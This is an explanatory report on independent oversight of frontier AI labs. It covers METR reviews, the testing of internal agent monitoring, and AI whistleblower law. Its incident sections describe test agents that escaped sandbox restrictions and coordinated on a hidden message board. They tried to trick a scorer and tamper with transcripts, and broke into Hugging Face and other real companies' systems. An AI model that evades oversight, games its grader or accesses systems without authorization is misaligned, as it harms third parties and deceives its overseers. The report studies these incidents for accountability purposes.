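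METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted draft of the report, an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests, all supplied by Anthropic. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions that mattered most to its judgment, and followed up in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what had happened with a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

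METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR considered this unlikely in such a limited model.

METR's review also changed the report. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three and nine, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the criticisms. Readers of the finished report see only the improved argument. METR also published its checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

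Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR thought the redactions were justified, and found that only the details about differences between models mattered to its conclusions. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had shared with METR. The public therefore learned that METR had seen an estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4, but not what the estimate was.

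Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, examines the reasons Anthropic gave for them. Anthropic said four of the redactions protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of those passages contained only other commercially sensitive information. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm.

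METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the facts that it disclosed only in private correspondence. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers were more revealing than a redacted training detail:

- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.
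- Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which reassured METR enough to downgrade its objection from significant to minor.
- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that its alignment was unlikely to be dramatically different. After learning more about how the training had changed, METR thought that the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 did not provide strong assurance about its successor.

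A policy document would not record a missed check like the failed scan. Anthropic handled the failure sensibly, but readers could not tell from the public report that it had happened.

METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low, but was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It was more confident that the risk was low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could observe this without inside access, but only after the release.

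### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model or models and read their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission.

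METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected them to get better at this in the following months. The companies' public documents alone could not have supported this judgment, because it depended on models and safeguards that the public could not examine.

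METR sent the four companies the public report a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. They did control much of the information that went into it. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use. A company could also redact or anonymise information about itself, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting supporting details and that the text does not note these removals.

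Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR offered this option because its work depends on good relationships with companies. For the same reason, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and is unusually open about these compromises for an evaluator, but the report does not identify which of the four companies monitors its agents worst.

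METR also tested monitoring more directly. In a project started by an Anthropic employee, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the company's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same with OpenAI's monitoring. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises found new weaknesses. A company can truthfully say that it monitors its internal agents, but until someone tries to get past the monitoring, neither its staff nor the public may know how easily a capable agent could do so.

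### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. They got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, a day after a security alert, and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

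Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and the outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research is 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI described what its agents and staff had done since May, and METR and Redwood studied how the agents behaved during the attack.

OpenAI openly describes the warnings it missed in its report, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. On 12 May an agent in training could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Such notes grew into the agents' message board. Around 26 May an internal team noticed both an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. The responders who let the test continue on 27 June had also identified the board.

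After the server crash of 4 July, OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not realise that the message board existed or that communication between agents mattered, although employees had noticed the board at least twice by then. Agents set up a new board on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. The company acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

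Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. OpenAI initially invited them for two days. They returned twice, for two days each time, because their drafts had raised questions about the data, and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also relied on AI agents for most of the reading, and those agents made the errors described earlier.

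METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that ExploitGym accidentally included many impossible tasks, and that agents given these tasks looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. In the introduction to its own report, OpenAI less specifically describes the agents' actions as a by-product of attempts to solve the test, though it discusses cheating later.

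Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that were supposed to prove they had completed their tasks. They did not simply submit the codes, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its code improperly. Much of their research, and the attack that grew out of it, was aimed at defeating this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check, so the codes would have worked.

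The transcripts also rule out an innocent misunderstanding, because agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. In the cases METR saw where agents wrote about tampering with their transcripts, they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people.

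OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigators were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the earlier warnings, the extent of the damage or its plans to prevent another attack.

They also could not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training. This is a serious gap because, according to OpenAI's own report, the main model was in training while agents were using the earlier message board, and training may have taught it to look for such boards. Shortly before starting work at OpenAI, METR had published a description of a full investigation, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reported that this could take weeks or months.

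OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. METR's private version included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one and had METR paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. METR says that, apart from what it noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. However, it admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

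Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticism is fair, if limited, and METR listed most of the gaps itself.

The outsiders provided good evidence about the agents but almost none about OpenAI's staff. The most damaging facts about actual practice, such as the decision in June to let the test continue, come from OpenAI alone. The company deserves credit for publishing them, but METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance and was not assigned to check it. To check the report, an investigator would need to speak to the staff who made that decision and read their messages from the time.

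### Anthropic's break-ins

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts.

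That search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff discovered them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among them. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The outside inquiry therefore helped expose an incident before METR reached any conclusions, because Anthropic had to work out exactly which records existed before it could hand them over.

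Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. After a longer analysis, it decided it had relied too much on that reasoning. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that Claude Mythos 5 in particular behaved recklessly. Anthropic published this less flattering account itself, so it is not a finding by outsiders.

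METR's agreement for this inquiry gives it access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents, although the list omits some of METR's longest reports. Until METR publishes its findings, the public account of what happened comes from Anthropic.

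### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's risk reports also consider whether AI could take over much of the research that improves AI, which might increase models' capabilities faster than people can make the models safe. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged this risk to be very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that judgment.

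METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it removed nothing.

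For the section on automated research, METR had much better access. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it received internal data from Anthropic and interviewed employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that learns late that its models have crossed one threshold has less time to prepare for the next.

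In a companion report, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely as an assistant to human researchers, who remained in control.

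Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews and is much less reliable than the benchmark scores. Even if it is accurate, a faster worker cannot speed up some parts of research, such as waiting for a long training run to finish.

The evidence for the acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of newer internal models make that hard to believe. Mowshowitz had expected this result, as had others who listened to what the companies were saying. METR added an independent examination of the data, and its staff found more acceleration than they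 had expected.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

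Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, now the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a reasonable concern, but the public still can't see the redacted evidence and has to rely on METR's judgment. This is better than relying on Anthropic's, since METR does not profit from Anthropic's models.

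METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably between 2025 and late 2026, and so did the share of its evidence that it could not publish. The two trends are probably connected, because a reviewer who sees only a polished report learns little confidential information. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, McCandlish said that this work began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have embedded access either, so neither review shows what METR's embedded team can achieve.

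### Which findings needed inside access?

Outsiders who test a public model can learn a good deal about what it can do and how it behaves, but not much about unreleased models, the systems that monitor them, or the people in charge.

| Finding | Could tests of a public model have revealed it? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sometimes misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's alignment tests missed | Largely | Tests and observations inside and outside Anthropic |
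| Anthropic's sabotage experiments had flaws, and a scan of its training environments was incomplete | No | Private answers to METR's questions |
| Internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | Partly; the agents' opportunity depends on internal safeguards | Tests of internal models, and information from four companies |
| Monitoring of internal agents had unknown weaknesses | No | Three weeks of testing inside each of two companies |
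| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer | No | Transcripts and the agents' message board |
| OpenAI's staff noticed the message board weeks before the attack | No | OpenAI's own investigation |
| A fourth Claude model had broken into real systems | No | Anthropic's preparation of records for METR |
| Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed | No; the newest models were unreleased | Internal benchmark scores |

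Several of the reassuring findings also needed inside access. For instance, METR could accept Anthropic's explanation of the failed scan only because it knew about the scan.

Most of these exercises examined models or companies' arguments about them. Facts about staff came up incidentally, often from the company itself. None of METR's completed assignments mainly examined whether employees followed their company's safety rules, so the lack of reported violations is not evidence that employees complied.

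## Can employees tell reviewers what they know?

An exemption, a skipped test or an overruled objection may leave no written record, but somebody in the company usually knows about it. According to a letter from 20 House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from *The New York Times*, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). If the account is accurate, an outside reviewer could have learned about the problem from one private conversation.

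### Six places to take a concern

| Route | Who learns the employee's identity | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, and anyone the manager tells | Nobody, unless company policy requires it |
| Anonymous line | Nobody, unless the details give the employee away | In California, a large developer, with monthly updates |
| Board | The directors, and perhaps the executives they question | Nobody, unless the board has made its own rule |
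| Outside assessor | The assessor; at OpenAI, also the company if the employee is not on the approved list | The company, as far as its contract with the assessor requires |
| Regulator | Officials | The company, if the agency has the power to demand answers |
| Press | The journalist, who may promise secrecy | Nobody |

Telling a manager is the quickest way to get most problems fixed, but it fails if the manager approved the shortcut that caused the problem. An anonymous reporting line bypasses the manager and hides the employee's name, but the content of the report can still point to who sent it. If only four people knew that someone had switched off a monitor, the company can narrow the source to those four.

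Employees can also approach directors, as one did in a hallway to tell them about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. The directors then have to ask executives about it, which may reveal who spoke to them. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and accused him of a leak. He claims this was a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

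### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreements could also forbid people from acknowledging that they existed, so a reviewer might not have known why a former employee would not talk. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI released current and former staff from them.

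In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance, confidentiality and employment agreements could illegally penalise people who went to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for the agreements twice that month but had not received them when he wrote to chief executive Sam Altman on 1 August, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI said that it had voided the non-disparagement terms and updated its documents, and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency.

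In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about the technology's risks. They also said companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and special corporate structures would not be enough to change this (NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

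The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to use agreements that prevent criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism by staff
- not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details about what had gone wrong. This made their warning hard to assess, but they could hardly have given many details if, as they said, confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking.

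### What California's law protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) turned part of this request into law. It forbids AI developers above a certain size from punishing "covered employees" for making certain reports, or from using any policy or contract to prevent those reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

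The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the transparency rules in the same law. In most cases, a catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

Those rules require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who reports that the company isn't following its framework is therefore reporting a violation of the law and doesn't need to show that anyone is in danger. This helps oversight because it protects reports that actual practice differs from formal policy. However, it covers only what the company put in its framework, so a vague framework gives employees less to report.

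SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. It does not mention journalists or outside assessors. A developer therefore may not stop a safety researcher from telling the attorney general about a disabled monitor, but the law does not prevent it from forbidding her to tell an outside assessor such as METR.

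SB 53 also sets some regular duties:

- Every developer it covers must either keep a notice of these rights on display in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.
- A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports.
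- The large developer must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken.
- It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

Quarterly reports to directors can come too late. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board around 26 May 2026, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. If someone had filed an anonymous report in May, the company could have met the quarterly deadline and still told its directors only after the attack.

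The quarterly reports go to the company's directors, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, should still receive the reports, because he is entitled to the information that the company's directors regularly get.

An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

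Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, still welcomed the secure channel, the protection of internal reports and the posting of rights in workplaces. One weakness is the law's narrow definition of a covered employee. In the fictional company described earlier, the engineer who exempted a code-testing tool from monitoring would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law still lets other employees report violations of SB 53, but it less clearly covers reports of dangers that break no law.

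Outsiders may not know which companies have these duties, because companies often keep secret how much computing power they use for training. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to exceed the law's computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to count as a large developer.

### A federal bill and the companies' own procedures

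Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate in May 2025. It would protect current employees, former staff and contractors who report dangers to public safety, public health or national security to federal officials, to Congress or within the company. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department did not decide within 180 days, sue in federal court. Like SB 53, the bill does not provide for reports to private assessors.

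In a letter of 29 October 2026, House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. A promise like this would be easier to get than a new law but harder for an employee to enforce.

The companies' policies include procedures for reporting failures to follow their safety frameworks. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible violations. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to board members. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees should report suspected violations through the Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI commits to investigating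 them.

Anthropic's procedure gives reports a clearer path to the board, but most still go first to the officer, who may have helped decide to accept the risk.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

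All three had been trying to keep it possible to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. That summer, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it to Greenblatt. These details come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Hindustan Times.

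On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

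Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they made public on 8 October, they denied being the source of the leak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

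| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's account | OpenAI's public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details | The same answer about Signal |
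| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI said that all three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

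Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for his warnings about monitoring. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believes the company punished all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

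### What remains unknown

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three employees after an investigation into sensitive information, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three mishandled confidential information and why OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI has not publicly said what the information was, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was.

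The researchers have given specific accounts that OpenAI could contradict, which makes the accounts somewhat more credible. But the researchers have an obvious interest in the outcome, and the disappearing messages removed evidence that might have supported either side. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They do protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they are a poor choice for official contact with an investigator because both parties may later need a record.

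Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that a company with good reasons for firing someone may still face legal, ethical and practical obstacles to publishing them. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. But the researchers say it also refused to give them its reasons in writing, which privacy does not explain. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the researchers directly.

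The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted answers by 13 November. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI answered, or what the SSC did with the researchers' letter.

SB 53 probably did not protect the conversations with METR and Greenblatt, who are not among its permitted recipients. The researchers' internal warnings are more likely to be protected, if the researchers had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. A worry about designs that companies might adopt could fail to meet that standard. If one of the three researchers sued and showed that such a warning had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to give a court much more detail than it has given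 the public.

Whatever OpenAI's motives, its remaining employees cannot tell which conduct to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations. He is not a neutral witness, but their fear would be understandable, since the man whose job was to talk to METR says he lost it for doing so in the wrong way. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

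The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. But OpenAI signed a new, though narrow, agreement with METR in November. The dismissals may not explain the narrow terms. In a post quoted by thezvi, Balesni recalls that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were already negotiating for small improvements in access that sounded far short of what employees have.

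### When the secret is also the warning

OpenAI has good reasons for strict rules. The Free Press Journal reports that, a few weeks before the article appeared, a Saudi national was arrested on suspicion of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. A leaked design could also help competitors build models that are harder to monitor, which the three researchers wanted to prevent. In their letter, they complain that the article about Astra undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits.

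A safety reviewer also needs to know about the same design, because it could weaken the company's monitors. An employee who tells the reviewer this may reveal both a trade secret and a serious risk.

Anthropic's rules exclude model architecture from what employees should share with METR, so an Anthropic researcher with the same worry as Balesni could run into the same restriction. A sensible compromise would be to let employees describe the effect of a design without explaining how it works. For example, if an employee said that "the new model writes down half as much of its reasoning", an assessor would know what to test and a competitor would learn little.

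Approval lists are harder to justify on security grounds. OpenAI's list of approved employees reduces how many secrets outsiders hear, but it adds limited protection against a public leak because OpenAI can already ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information. The list can also discourage employees with bad news from talking to reviewers, especially a junior engineer who would not want OpenAI to know about the conversation.

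### Making it safer to talk

Private interviews work best if the assessor chooses whom to interview. Suppose 60 people work on a model, and six of them know that somebody switched off a monitor. An assessor who interviews ten of the 60 at random has about a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the six. If fear keeps three of the six silent, the chance of meeting someone who will talk falls to about 43%. As with samples of records, the calculation no longer holds if the company chooses the ten.

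Choosing interviewees at random also protects the source. After ten private interviews, managers who learn that the assessor knows about the monitor cannot easily tell who mentioned it. But the protection is weak if the assessor has to ask the company to confirm the fact, as Apollo may have to under OpenAI's attestation rule. An assessor could hide the source better by requesting all of that month's monitoring records and finding the gap in them.

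A named contact on the board would help with problems that managers already know about and have decided to accept, like the weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could let employees write to a particular SSC member, who would have to acknowledge the message within a few days and keep the writer's name from executives. But unless the committee has its own staff to investigate, the member would have to ask those same managers for an explanation.

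Advance permission to share defined categories of information most directly addresses the dispute over the three researchers. A company could let any employee tell its assessors about incidents, exceptions, missed tests and monitoring failures, and list the few subjects that are off limits. It could also provide an approved messaging system that keeps records, with rules on when the company may read them. Employees who followed these rules would have a clear defence against accusations of leaking, and the company would have better evidence against anyone who broke them.

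This permission should come before the other two measures, because a private room is of little use to an employee who does not know what she may say in it. It also takes little effort, and Anthropic already has a version of it. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' letter, which asked for such rules, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI has since given them to all its staff.

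## What can governments inspect or compel?

An embedded assessor sees what the company's contract allows. Some government offices are similarly limited, because they test models only with the developer's consent. Others have powers to compel access, though in late 2026 most of these powers were new and some had not yet taken effect.

Government powers also differ in whether they cover only the model or the developer's conduct as well. A government office could have tested every model OpenAI released in 2026 without learning that staff decided on 27 June to let the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack continue.

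### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory right to examine models, so it relies on developers to give it access before release. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it in 2025 and focused its work on security, and they could change its focus again without a new law.

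Developers have given the institute considerable access. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had shared unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, models that did not refuse dangerous requests, and the reasoning of the system that monitors users' conversations. The institute's testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. This access went well beyond what the public could test, but it covered only models and their safeguards, and OpenAI chose what to share.

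AISI's access became less certain a year later. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, which had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

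Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its story. Companies often release a model within weeks of finishing it, so even a short wait for American testing could use up all the time in which AISI's findings might still affect the release.

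### The US center and the unpublished framework

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Earlier sections called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its name before President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

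It also tests models by agreement, with some success. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, a faster result than most legal procedures could have produced.

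By November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, apparently an automated summary of the same Associated Press story, adds that one director lasted only days in April, that a second resigned after a few months, and that critics fear officials could soften findings to favour the industry. None of these accounts describes a case of this, but it is hard for anyone outside government to check when the center has stopped publishing.

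An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a separate arrangement. The National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, would run classified tests of models' cyber capabilities (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The order disclaims any power to license models or require approval before release (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026).

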